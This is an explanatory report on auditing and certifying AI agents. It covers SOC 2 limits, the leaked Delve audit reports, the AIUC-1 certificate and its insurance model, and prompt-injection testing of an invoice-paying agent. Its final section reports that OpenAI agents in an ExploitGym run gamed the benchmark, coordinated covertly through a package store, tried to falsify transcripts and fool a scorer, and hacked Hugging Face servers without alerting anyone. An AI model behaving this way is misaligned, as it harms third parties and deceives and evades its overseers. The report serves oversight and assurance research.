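The harness vendor depends on a cloud company and a model provider, and its SOC 2 report can cover each of them in one of two ways. Under the inclusive method, the vendor describes the supplier's relevant controls and the accountant tests them too. Under the carve-out method, the vendor names the supplier's service and the controls it expects there, but the accountant checks only how the vendor supervises the supplier, for instance whether someone reads the supplier's own SOC 2 report each year. Carve-outs are far more common, because a large cloud company has little reason to let every customer's accountant inspect it.

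The vendor also lists controls that its customers must operate, known as complementary user entity controls. It might require the manufacturer to remove the accounts of employees who leave and to confirm any new bank details. The accountant does not check whether customers do this.

A clean opinion is therefore conditional. The accountant concludes that the vendor's service meets the criteria if the carved-out suppliers' controls work and the customer operates the controls on its list. To rely on that conclusion, the manufacturer has to obtain evidence from the suppliers that their controls work, and must also operate the controls on its own list. The suppliers and customers do not sign this division of duties, and a customer that never reads the report may not know what it is supposed to do.

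### The invoice agent under SOC 2

Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent has a clean Type II report that covers security. The table shows how the report might treat each part.

| Part | Likely treatment | What the accountant leaves unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Included | Whether a hostile invoice can trigger a payment |
| Cloud servers | Carved out | The cloud company's own controls |
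| Language model | Carved out | How often the model obeys instructions hidden in an invoice |
| Accounting connector | Carved out, or outside the system if the customer installs it | The connector's code and updates |
| Confirmation of new bank accounts | Customer's control | Whether anyone at the manufacturer does it |

The manufacturer could still learn from the report which of the vendor's employees can read its invoices, whether the vendor reviews changes before releasing them, and how it handles incidents. The IBM testers who broke into a coding assistant reached copies of other projects' code, and keeping customers' data separate is a normal subject for a SOC 2 examination.

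A SOC 2 examination covers the vendor's controls, and an agent can follow a hidden instruction even when every control operates as described. The vendor could add a control requiring its staff to attack the agent every quarter. The accountant would then check that the staff ran the tests and dealt with the findings, but would not necessarily judge the quality of the attacks. The criteria set no maximum success rate for prompt injection.

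The processing integrity category, which covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, is closest to what the manufacturer wants to know. But a vendor can leave it out, and a buyer who sees only a SOC 2 badge will not notice. If the vendor includes it, the accountant could test a control that compares each payment with the supplier register. The test would be good evidence about that control, but not about attacks that bypass it.

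The timing of the examination also matters more for agents than for most software. If the examination period ended in June and the vendor switched to a new model in August, a manufacturer that signs in October relies on tests of a different agent. Vendors often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter", which they write themselves, stating that nothing important has changed.

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme, launched in October 2025, covers some of what SOC 2 omits. It uses the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which includes a control for prompt injection. At the first level, a company publishes its own answers to the matrix's questionnaire. The second level adds an outside certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Buyers therefore get answers to more relevant questions, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI, so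 the assessor may never test whether a forged invoice deceives a particular agent. Another recent offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, an insurance-linked certificate for AI agents.

### The leaked Delve reports

Delve sells software that collects evidence and prepares companies for SOC 2 and similar examinations. The company started in 2023, went through the start-up programme Y Combinator and raised $32 million in 2025. By March 2026 it reported having more than 1,700 customers.

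In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that anyone could open a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports, and alleged that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that human error had made the spreadsheet public but that the accusations were false. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, the detailed allegations followed on 18 March 2026. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), written by an anonymous group of customers, analysed 575 leaked files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and the rest forms for another standard.

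The figure of 493 out of 494 reports, often repeated in news coverage, counts those that contained one particular sentence about security software on employees' devices. The reports were not necessarily identical throughout. The sentence comes from the system description, which the company being audited is supposed to write and often bases on a template. Its repetition suggests that customers did little to describe their own systems, but it is not evidence about the accountants.

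The evidence about the accountants' own section is stronger. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and DeepDelver found the same test procedures and conclusions in all of them. In every report, the accountant supposedly could not test four controls because the relevant event had not occurred. For three of the controls, that event was the customer reporting a security incident, changing key staff or losing a client of its own during the period. The fourth control was having cybersecurity insurance, which supposedly could not be tested because there had been no incident, although an accountant can check an insurance policy without one.

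Chance does not explain this pattern well. Even if each company had a 95% chance of losing no client in its three-month period, the probability that all 259 would lose none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. This calculation treats the reports as independent. Some of the files may have been tests or duplicates, but removing a few dozen would not change the conclusion much.

DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained test results and a favourable opinion, although the customer had not yet added its description, system diagram or signature. If these drafts show the normal order of work, someone wrote the opinion before an accountant could have known which system to examine. One draft had the cover of one audit firm and the licence number of another. In others, the passages on cloud hosting differed only in the name of the customer's cloud company.

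The account of DeepDelver's dealings with Delve is harder to verify, but it reflects badly on DeepDelver, the customer, as well as on Delve. According to this account, the platform offered ready-made minutes for board meetings that had not happened, and a public "trust page" listed security measures before the customer had done any work. The customer adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them, and it kept quiet when an automated tool gave false answers to a buyer's security questions.

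### Delve's answer

Delve denied the central charge within days. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve states that it provides software and draft reports. Independent, licensed auditors test the controls, it says, and only they issue the final reports and opinions. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve attributes the similarities between reports to common standards and to templates that the auditors supply. It describes the ready-made minutes and policies as starting points for customers to edit. In a later post, quoted by Infinity Compliance, Delve added that it had "never signed an audit report".

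This answer explains the shared sentence in the system descriptions and perhaps the shared list of tests, but not why the results were the same for 259 companies or why they appeared in drafts with no system description. Delve could reply that a draft is not an opinion until an accountant has done the testing and signed it. DeepDelver anticipated this argument and compared several drafts with the published versions. In one case, the only difference was the accountant's digital signature.

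The leaked files cannot fully establish whether the accountants did any testing of their own, which is the most important question in the affair. An accountant who left the draft unchanged might have tested everything and agreed with it. The accountants' working papers would show which evidence they inspected and when, but these are not public.

Delve's second statement, Kaushik's *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more conciliatory. Kaushik apologised for falling short of the company's standards, and Delve offered free re-audits, removed some firms from its auditor network and stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also says that an attacker became a customer under false pretences, stole company data and used it for a smear campaign. Even if that is true, stolen reports can still be accurate evidence. He complains of fabricated claims, but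 his specific examples concern the product's use of AI and open-source code, its automated tests and its policy templates, not the accountants' conclusions.

DeepDelver names Accorp as the firm that handled most of the SOC 2 reports. Development Corporate, a consultancy, reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve. That denial does not settle who did the work, because a firm can examine a platform's customers without being formally affiliated with the platform. Development Corporate also describes screenshots, leaked later, of an internal Delve channel called "Project Audit Automation".

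### Consequences for Delve and its customers

Delve's chief operating officer said that Y Combinator and Delve had "parted ways". Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* also reports that Insight Partners, the lead investor, deleted posts about its investment and later restored the main one.

Delve's customers had to decide how far to trust their reports. One was LiteLLM, which makes a gateway that passes requests from applications to language models, so a harness vendor might well use it. TechInformed notes that LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification and that, according to TechCrunch, Delve had handled the work. On 30 March, Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta* announced that the company would redo both certifications with Vanta, another compliance platform, and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM has since announced the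 resulting SOC 2 report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

Context AI, another customer, made a similar change after the March reports about Delve. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* quotes the company as saying that it had moved from Delve to Vanta and hired the audit firm Insight Assurance for new examinations. A better audit might not have prevented Context AI's security incident, which was serious, since companies with sound reports are also attacked. Both customers replaced the platform and the auditor, but the company under examination still pays for both.

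No court or state accountancy board is known to have ruled on the allegations. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face liability. A Delve customer could therefore be liable for statements it made to its own buyers, even if it believed they were true.

### Who pays and who reads

SOC 2 uses an auditee-pays model, in which the company under examination chooses its accountant and pays the fee. The company usually wants a clean report quickly so that it can close a sale. An accountant who asks for more evidence takes more of the company's time, and one who issues a qualified opinion may lose the client. The people who would benefit most from a stricter examination, such as the manufacturer, do not pay for it and have no say in who performs it. Financial audits have the same weakness.

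A compliance platform can make the conflict worse by recommending the accountant. Suppose an accounting firm earns $5,000 per report and one platform sends it 300 clients a year. A dispute with one client puts $5,000 at risk, but the firm loses $1.5 million a year if the platform stops recommending it because its examinations are slow. The platform also gathers the evidence, and in Delve's case supplied draft reports, so an accountant under time pressure can do most of the job without contacting the client's engineers.

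Low prices limit how much work an accountant can do. DeepDelver writes that Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, but when the customer mentioned a competitor, it dropped the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a penetration test. When the group approached a certification firm directly, the firm offered both SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for under $2,000. At $200 an hour, that would pay for less than ten hours of work.

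Buyers could counter these pressures by rejecting poor reports, but few look closely. The head of a company that sells vendor-assessment software writes in Corporate Compliance Insights that procurement teams demand the report and then move on. In DeepDelver's experience, many large buyers never opened the report, but others asked for the penetration test and risk assessment behind it, and those requests exposed the problem.

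Even a diligent buyer has trouble recognising a templated report. SOC 2 reports are restricted to people who know the service, so the manufacturer would typically see only one from each vendor. An accountant quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* says that any five reports from some firms are identical except for the client's logo, but a buyer with one report cannot make that comparison. The Delve leak accidentally made the comparison possible, much as public logs let researchers compare certificates that an auditor had missed.

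The audited company does have one strong reason to want a careful auditor. KPMG points out that if the auditor turns out not to have been independent, the company's report loses credibility and the company bears the consequences. But that risk seems remote to a start-up with a sale to close this month, which would have to pay immediately for a more thorough examination.

### The accountants' response

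The AICPA's magazine published its "fast and easy" article in February 2026, a month before DeepDelver's post. It warned that some software vendors promised SOC 2 results within weeks or even hours and passed the work to networks of small accounting firms. It advised companies to check the accountant's capacity and ask how the accountant selects samples. The AICPA has an interest in the matter because its members lose business to cheaper competitors. The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible. The article accepted that software can save work by pulling evidence directly from a client's systems, and directed its criticism at vendors that try to dictate how accountants do the examination.

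In April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* set out how the profession's ethics code applies to these arrangements. The accountant must set the examination fee, so a platform that includes the audit in a package may compromise the accountant's independence if it controls that fee. Other warning signs are fixed deadlines, exclusive referrals, clauses that forbid criticism of the platform and charges for access to evidence. An accountant may have to disclose referral fees to the client in writing. If no safeguard reduces a serious threat to an acceptable level, the accountant should decline the work.

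These rules directly address the conflict between the platform and the accountant, but the accountant has to judge whether the threat is serious. A firm that gets most of its clients from one platform has the strongest motive to decide its own safeguards are adequate.

The AICPA also relies on peer review, in which one accounting firm inspects a sample of another's work, normally every three years. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new instructions from May 2026. Reviewers should ask how a firm uses outside platforms and whether its timetables are reasonable. If they see a higher risk, they may select several SOC 2 examinations, often about five, from different partners. They then compare the reports with one another and with those from earlier years, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If a firm has not tailored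 its work to each client, the reviewer will probably class the examinations as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its completed work.

AICPA staff planned, from 1 June, to contact the people leading scheduled peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and help them choose which examinations to inspect. For some reviews, a specialist also checks whether the peer reviewer reached the right conclusion.

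The instructions are well suited to detecting the alleged Delve pattern. If all of a firm's reports came from one template, comparing five would almost certainly reveal it, and the reviewer could also look at the working papers, which DeepDelver never saw. The method is weaker when a firm takes shortcuts only for some clients. If a fifth of its reports are copies, five reports chosen at random will include at least two copies only about 26% of the time. Reviewers can improve the odds by choosing the fastest or cheapest examinations.

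Peer review also has limits that better sampling cannot fix. A firm may sign hundreds of reports between reviews. Peer review does not cover people who sign without a licence or firms that have not enrolled, and Pawlicki says both practices break state law. A state accountancy board, not the peer reviewer, can take away a firm's licence.

Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends checking an audit firm's peer review status in a public AICPA database, but that status alone may offer little protection. When the Delve allegations appeared, Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* reassured customers that its auditor, Accorp, had been through AICPA peer review. If both that statement and the allegations about Accorp are correct, the earlier form of peer review did not stop the alleged conduct. Buyers should also find out when the firm was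 last reviewed and whether the review included any SOC 2 work.

The new instructions make careless work riskier for accountants, which could change their behaviour if peer reviewers apply the instructions firmly. But the pressure on accountants remains, because the vendor of the invoice agent will still choose and pay its accountant, and a platform may still recommend one. Peer reviewers have the same conflict of interest, since the firm under review normally chooses and pays them. Removing the conflict from audits would require someone other than the audited company, such as a regulator or a group of buyers, to choose or pay the auditor.

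## AIUC-1: a certificate tied to insurance

Another way to keep a certifier careful is to make it lose money when a product it approved fails. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, has built its business on this idea. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to supply the insurance, audits and certificates that businesses would want before using AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers prompt injection and unauthorised tool calls, which a SOC 2 report can leave out.

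Certified vendors include ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and Fin, which makes a customer service agent. BlackLine, an accounting software company, is the certified vendor most like the vendor of the invoice agent. It said on 18 November that it was the first platform for agent-run financial operations to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

### Fifty-one requirements in six domains

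AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements. AIUC included it in its *Response to Consultation*, a filing with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Examples relevant to the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's data access to what its task needs |
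| Security | 10 | Filter inputs, and have outsiders attack the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Test internally before major changes |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls, and have outsiders test them |
| Accountability | 15 | Name who approves each kind of change, and log the agent's actions |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use of the agent for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and similar weapons |

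Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor "should" have and others that it "may" have. The requirement on unsafe tool calls, for example, covers a list of authorised tools, limits on transactions and records of each call. For the invoice agent, these controls could cap the size of a payment or stop the agent from editing supplier records.

Human approval for sensitive actions is an optional, supplemental control. An invoice agent could therefore earn the certificate even if nobody confirms new bank accounts, a check that would probably have stopped the forged invoice. Documents on how the platform and the deployer divide responsibility are also optional, so the certificate does not guarantee that the manufacturer will receive the kind of division CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance recommend.

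Frequent revision lets AIUC respond quickly to new attacks. *AIUC-1 Explained*, an article by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many controls for voice agents. But two vendors with current certificates may have met different versions of the standard, so a buyer needs to know which version the auditor used.

### From scoping to certificate

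The auditing firm Schellman describes the process in Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). With AIUC's own account of the final decision, it has five steps:

1. The vendor defines which agents to submit. A vendor with several usually starts with the riskiest.
2. AIUC reviews the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards, and identifies gaps.
3. AIUC helps the vendor close the gaps.
4. AIUC attacks the agent and records how it responds.
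5. An accredited auditor compares the evidence with the requirements. AIUC then reviews the results and decides whether to issue the certificate.

Schellman says this takes most organisations four to eight weeks, while Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* gives four to ten. The vendor receives a report of about 100 pages with the certificate, according to the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, in which AIUC and Schellman explain the scheme. The report is more useful to a buyer than the badge on the vendor's website because it can show which agent the auditor examined and what the tests found.

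The certificate is valid for 12 months, and the vendor must go through a new audit to renew it. AIUC also retests the agent at least every three months. Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test, such as how long the vendor has to repair it. Unless its contract requires notice, the manufacturer might not learn that the agent had failed a test and that the vendor was still working on the problem.

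### What the adversarial tests can establish

AIUC tests agents with thousands of scenarios that it developed from real incidents. Mindgard puts the number at over 5,000 but points out that many are variants of the same attack. For example, a tester can put one injected instruction in a user's message, then hide it in a document that the agent retrieves, then translate it into another language. Human testers may add longer attacks that manipulate the agent over several steps.

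The total of 5,000 scenarios is a poor guide to any one agent's security, because many of them may not apply to it. Attacks on a voice agent, for example, are mostly irrelevant to an agent that pays invoices. If 200 of the scenarios involve instructions hidden in business documents, and the invoice agent resists all 200, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as about 3/200, or 1.5%, at 95% confidence (by the statistical "rule of three"). At that rate, an attacker who sent 50 forged invoices would have about a 53% chance of redirecting at least one payment (1 − 0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 0.53), if each attempt were independent. A skilled attacker could do better by looking for attacks that AIUC had not tried.

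None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum success rate for attacks. A vendor must arrange the tests, assign someone to handle each finding and set deadlines by severity. In its filing, AIUC recommends that the assessor's report also record the passing criteria, any retest results and the remaining risk. The institution that uses the agent should then decide whether that risk is acceptable. The manufacturer can make that decision only if the vendor shares the detailed results.

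Even with these limits, the tests provide evidence that a SOC 2 examination usually does not, because someone outside the vendor attacks the assembled agent, including its harness and tools, several times a year.

### Who does what

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and revise the standard | AIUC, with advice from a group of corporate security executives |
| Accredit auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the agent and the auditor | Vendor |
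| Find gaps and help to close them | AIUC |
| Attack the agent | AIUC |
| Collect evidence and report on the controls | Accredited auditor |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Design and price the insurance | AIUC |
| Pay claims | Partner insurer |

Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first accredited auditor. Coalfire (2026) followed with provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba, an accounting firm, names BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as further members of the group. AIUC controls accreditation itself, and no outside body approves the auditors, which is unusual. For ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how organisations manage AI, separate accreditation bodies approve the certifiers under rules in ISO/IEC 42006.

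AIUC also tests repairs that it helped the vendor make. Accountants call this a self-review threat, because people tend to be less critical of work they took part in. Schellman says it only assesses companies and does not advise them. That protects the auditor's part of the process, but AIUC performs the attacks and makes the final decision.

The standard requires "third-party" testing. AIUC is a third party in that it is separate from the vendor, but it earns money when vendors seek certification and buy insurance.

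### The joint offering with the AICPA

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance service for AI systems and agents. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 schemes.

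The SOC 2 evidence covers the vendor's general controls. AIUC-1 would give the manufacturer additional evidence of how the agent responds to hidden instructions, and AIUC would renew that evidence each quarter.

The offering appears to leave AIUC's roles unchanged. Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November, two weeks after the launch, that it had progressed to full accreditation for AIUC-1, so auditors evidently still need AIUC's approval. Accounting firms such as Schellman offered both services before the partnership. The AICPA contributes its reputation and its existing rules for accountants, including peer review of SOC 2 work. These rules do not require the company that attacks the agent to be separate from the company that issues its certificate.

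### How insurance could make a certifier strict

An accountant who approves a bad product collects a fee and rarely pays for the resulting harm, whereas an insurer does pay for it. If certified agents often fail, claims use up the premiums, so a company that both certifies and insures agents should reject weak ones and tighten its standard after each loss. Fortune reported that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, made a version of this argument at the launch. According to a company profile in Why You Should Join, a start-up newsletter, AIUC also ties its underwriting to audit results, which would let safer vendors get better terms.

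The argument depends on how much of each loss falls on the certifier. Suppose AIUC earns a profit *f* from a vendor whose agent has a probability *q* of causing an insured loss *L* during the year. If AIUC bears a share *s* of that loss, it gains from approving the agent as long as:

*f* > *q* × *s* × *L*

An agent might bring AIUC a profit of $30,000 before losses and carry a 2% chance of a $5 million loss. If AIUC bore the whole loss, its expected cost would be $100,000, so it would have to refuse the agent, demand repairs or charge much more. If it bore 1% of the loss, its expected cost would be $1,000, and approving the agent would be profitable.

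AIUC itself probably bears only a small share of the losses. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and signs up customers on behalf of a partner insurer, and Beazley has been named as one. The partner issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC receives a commission on the premiums. That commission may rise if claims stay low, which is the basis for the founders' reply that they have "skin in the game".

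This arrangement still gives AIUC some reason to be careful. After a run of bad losses, its partner could lower the commission or end the relationship, and AIUC would then lose much of its business. The partner also has a strong motive to check AIUC's work before accepting the risk. But the manufacturer cannot see this discipline, and it is slow, because a large claim may come years after AIUC earned its commission.

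Insurance also affects prices more directly than it affects certificates. Even an insurer that bears every loss can accept a risky agent if the premium is high enough. The manufacturer would see the same certificate whether the vendor paid a low premium or a very high one. It could learn more by asking the vendor for the premium, the coverage limit and any special conditions.

For some vendors the incentive may be missing altogether, because they can buy the certificate without the insurance. If such a vendor's agent later pays a thief, neither AIUC nor its partner owes anything.

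### What the policies cover

AIUC said at its launch that its policies would cover losses of up to $50 million, with backing from unnamed insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The policies insure AI vendors, to help them protect their business customers. The manufacturer would therefore normally have to claim against the vendor of its invoice agent, and the vendor would claim on the policy. If the vendor's contract limited its liability to one year's fees, the manufacturer might recover little despite the policy's high limit.

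ElevenLabs bought the first policy. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of a February interview with Kvist, says the policy covers financial loss from hallucinations (false statements that a model produces) and data leakage. If a forged invoice leads an agent to redirect a payment, the loss may fit neither category, because the agent followed the attacker's instruction correctly and leaked nothing. Coverage would depend on the policy's exact wording, including how it treats unauthorised actions.

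No paid claim on an AIUC policy is publicly known, so nobody can yet tell from claims whether certified agents cause fewer losses. If 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones caused a claim each year, a researcher would need to follow about 1,100 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In an episode of Security & GRC Decoded, a podcast on compliance, AIUC staff say that past loss data are a poor guide to AI risks. The insurer must therefore base its prices largely on judgement and simulated losses, and it has only weak evidence with which to correct a certifier that is too lenient.

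### Other insurers are excluding AI losses

The manufacturer might expect its own insurance to pay if AIUC's does not. Most existing policies neither mention AI agents nor exclude them. Insurers call this "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report that AIUC published with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and universities, argues that insurers have largely failed to price this risk. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that, according to the report, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may fall under such policies.

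Insurers have begun to state whether they cover AI risks. A standard form from January 2026 lets US insurers exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Rosanes also cites research by the broker Willis, which found that professional liability insurers went within a year from not mentioning AI to either explicitly covering it or absolutely excluding it. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover less visibly, by revising definitions or adding questions to application forms.

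Policies that do cover AI may pay much less than their stated limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of $5 million of cyber cover that would pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. It also notes that cyber policies are usually written with an intruder in mind. When a company's own agent deletes records with valid credentials, nobody has broken in, so the policy may not apply. The forged invoice raises a similar problem because the attacker only sent an email and the agent used its own permissions to pay.

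Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) points out that insurers' customers rely on a small number of model providers. If the makers of 50 insured agents used the same model, a single bad update could cause losses at all of them in the same week. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, lists very large possible losses and the difficulty of judging a customer's risk among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. A good certificate would help insurers judge risk but would do little about very large losses. AIUC's report describes a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses.

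AIUC benefits if companies fear these gaps, because it sells insurance that fills them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* cites a Financial Times report that some in the industry consider the warnings exaggerated and part of a campaign to sell new products. Rajiv Dattani, one of AIUC's founders, responded that legal liability had held back the use of AI at larger companies. The new exclusions support his view that buyers face uncertainty, though they are not evidence for the $100 billion scenario. They also show that an insurer worried about AI can stop covering the loss, which is simpler than requiring stricter certification.

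### The criticism from Zeltser and Korman

The security executive Lenny Zeltser gives the most detailed criticism in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He first objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and data flows to submit. The vendor of the invoice agent could submit the part that reads invoices and leave out the part that makes payments. The certificate would be accurate, but a buyer who did not read the scope could easily misunderstand it.

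In its July filing, AIUC proposed a definition of an agent for the Financial Stability Board's glossary. It defines an agent as software that pursues a goal someone else has set and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. AIUC defines an "agentic system" separately, to include the tools, permissions and human oversight around the agent. Adopting these definitions in AIUC-1 would help buyers compare certificates, but the vendor would still choose which system to submit. Requiring the certificate's scope to include every tool the agent can use to move money would address that problem more directly.

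Zeltser's second objection is that the vendor chooses its auditor, which puts the auditor under the same pressure to please the client as under SOC 2. AIUC-1 has one advantage over SOC 2 here because AIUC conducts the technical tests itself, so a vendor cannot switch to a more lenient tester. But if AIUC's test scenarios omit an important attack, every certified agent could share the same weakness. AIUC acknowledges in its filing that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create false confidence.

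The third objection, which Zeltser attributes to security researcher Zack Korman, is that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step because it writes the standard, tests agents, issues certificates and sells insurance. A stricter standard might reduce the number of certified vendors, each of which is a potential insurance customer. When an agent narrowly fails a test, the employees who judge the result work for a company that wants to sell the vendor a policy.

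Zeltser compares this with credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them, while investors bear the losses if the bonds fail. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the financial crisis of 2008. AIUC's founders reply that their case is different because they also run an insurance business, so losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. TBPN Digest reports that AIUC modelled its standard on SOC 2 and the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

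The founders' reply would be convincing if AIUC kept a large share of every loss. If it mainly earns commission, as Mindgard reports, its position is closer to that of a credit rating agency than they suggest, although AIUC's commission falls when there are losses and a rating agency had no commission that fell when a bond defaulted. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing the share of losses it bears, the proportion of certified vendors that buy insurance and the number of agents that fail its tests. Outsiders could then judge its incentive without seeing vendors' confidential reports.

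Combining the roles also has advantages. A company that investigates claims learns how agents fail in practice, and it can write new tests for those failures within a quarter. Separate organisations would have to share that information, which insurers and vendors often treat as confidential. As a compromise, AIUC could keep writing scenarios while an unrelated laboratory ran them and another body issued the certificate.

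### The invoice agent after a model change

Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent is certified, and AIUC completes a quarterly test on 1 April. On 8 April the vendor replaces the language model with a newer one. The next outside test is due by 1 July, twelve weeks later, and the certificate remains valid in the meantime. If the manufacturer's agent processes 400 invoices a week, it will handle about 4,800 in that time with a model that AIUC has not tested in this product.

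AIUC-1 requires the vendor to decide which changes need formal approval, name the person responsible and test the system before those changes take effect. But the vendor's own staff run these tests and judge the results, and none of the 51 requirements calls for an outside test when the model changes.

| Evidence from the certificate | Its value after the change |
|---|---|
| AIUC's tests for prompt injection and tool calls | Low, since they describe how the agent behaved with the old model |
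| Payment limits and the list of authorised tools | Largely unchanged, if software outside the model enforces them |
| Data storage and employee access | Unchanged, unless the new model runs at another company |
| Approval records and internal tests | Useful, but they come from the vendor |
| Insurance | Depends on whether the policy covers the changed agent |

In its filing, AIUC recommends more than its own standard requires. A change to the underlying model is first on its list of changes that should lead a financial institution to reassess an agent. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment, in which the institution identifies the controls and tests that the change affects and repeats only those. For the invoice agent, the institution would repeat the tests for injection, hallucination and tool calls, but could keep its review of data storage if the data stayed in the same place.

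The vendor may not know that the model has changed. If it requests a model by a general name, the model provider can replace the version behind that name. The vendor's change procedure works only if the vendor learns of the update, so the vendor should request an exact version or have the provider promise to notify it of updates.

The manufacturer may also have set up the agent differently from the configuration AIUC tested, for example by giving it a higher payment limit or connecting it to a different accounting system. AIUC says that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular customer has configured the agent properly. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

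For a payment agent, the manufacturer could go further and require the vendor to notify it of each new model and repeat the relevant attacks before using that model. Until the results arrived, a person at the manufacturer could confirm every change to a supplier's bank account.

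## Outside investigators inside AI companies: METR, OpenAI and Anthropic

The vendor of the invoice agent can test a new model before using it, but it cannot see how the model's developer uses its models internally. AI companies run their newest models on their own servers before releasing them to customers, and they sometimes switch off safeguards for testing. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders examine some of this internal use. Most of the investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR cannot force a company to answer, so its findings depend on what the company agrees to show it.

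### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an experiment with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can attack software. Each agent receives a target program and a description of one flaw in it, and must use that flaw to obtain a "flag", data that proves the agent broke in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw.

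Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Every sandbox could install software from the same internal package store, and one agent noticed that it could leave messages there by creating folders with meaningful names. Late on 8 July it posted a request for help there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store.

The agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. This took less than four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. But the agents had read the benchmark's research paper and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted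 the flags for full marks.

Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, tamper with the scoring and falsify their own transcripts. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords and keys exposed on the internet. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. The next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose unrelated files, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own commands on the company's servers. The agents worked partly from a server they had taken over from a customer of the cloud company Modal.

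About 700 agents joined the attack. Many stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

The agents did not warn anyone either, although many recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did.

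### The questions OpenAI agreed to

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed on seven questions with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
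7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

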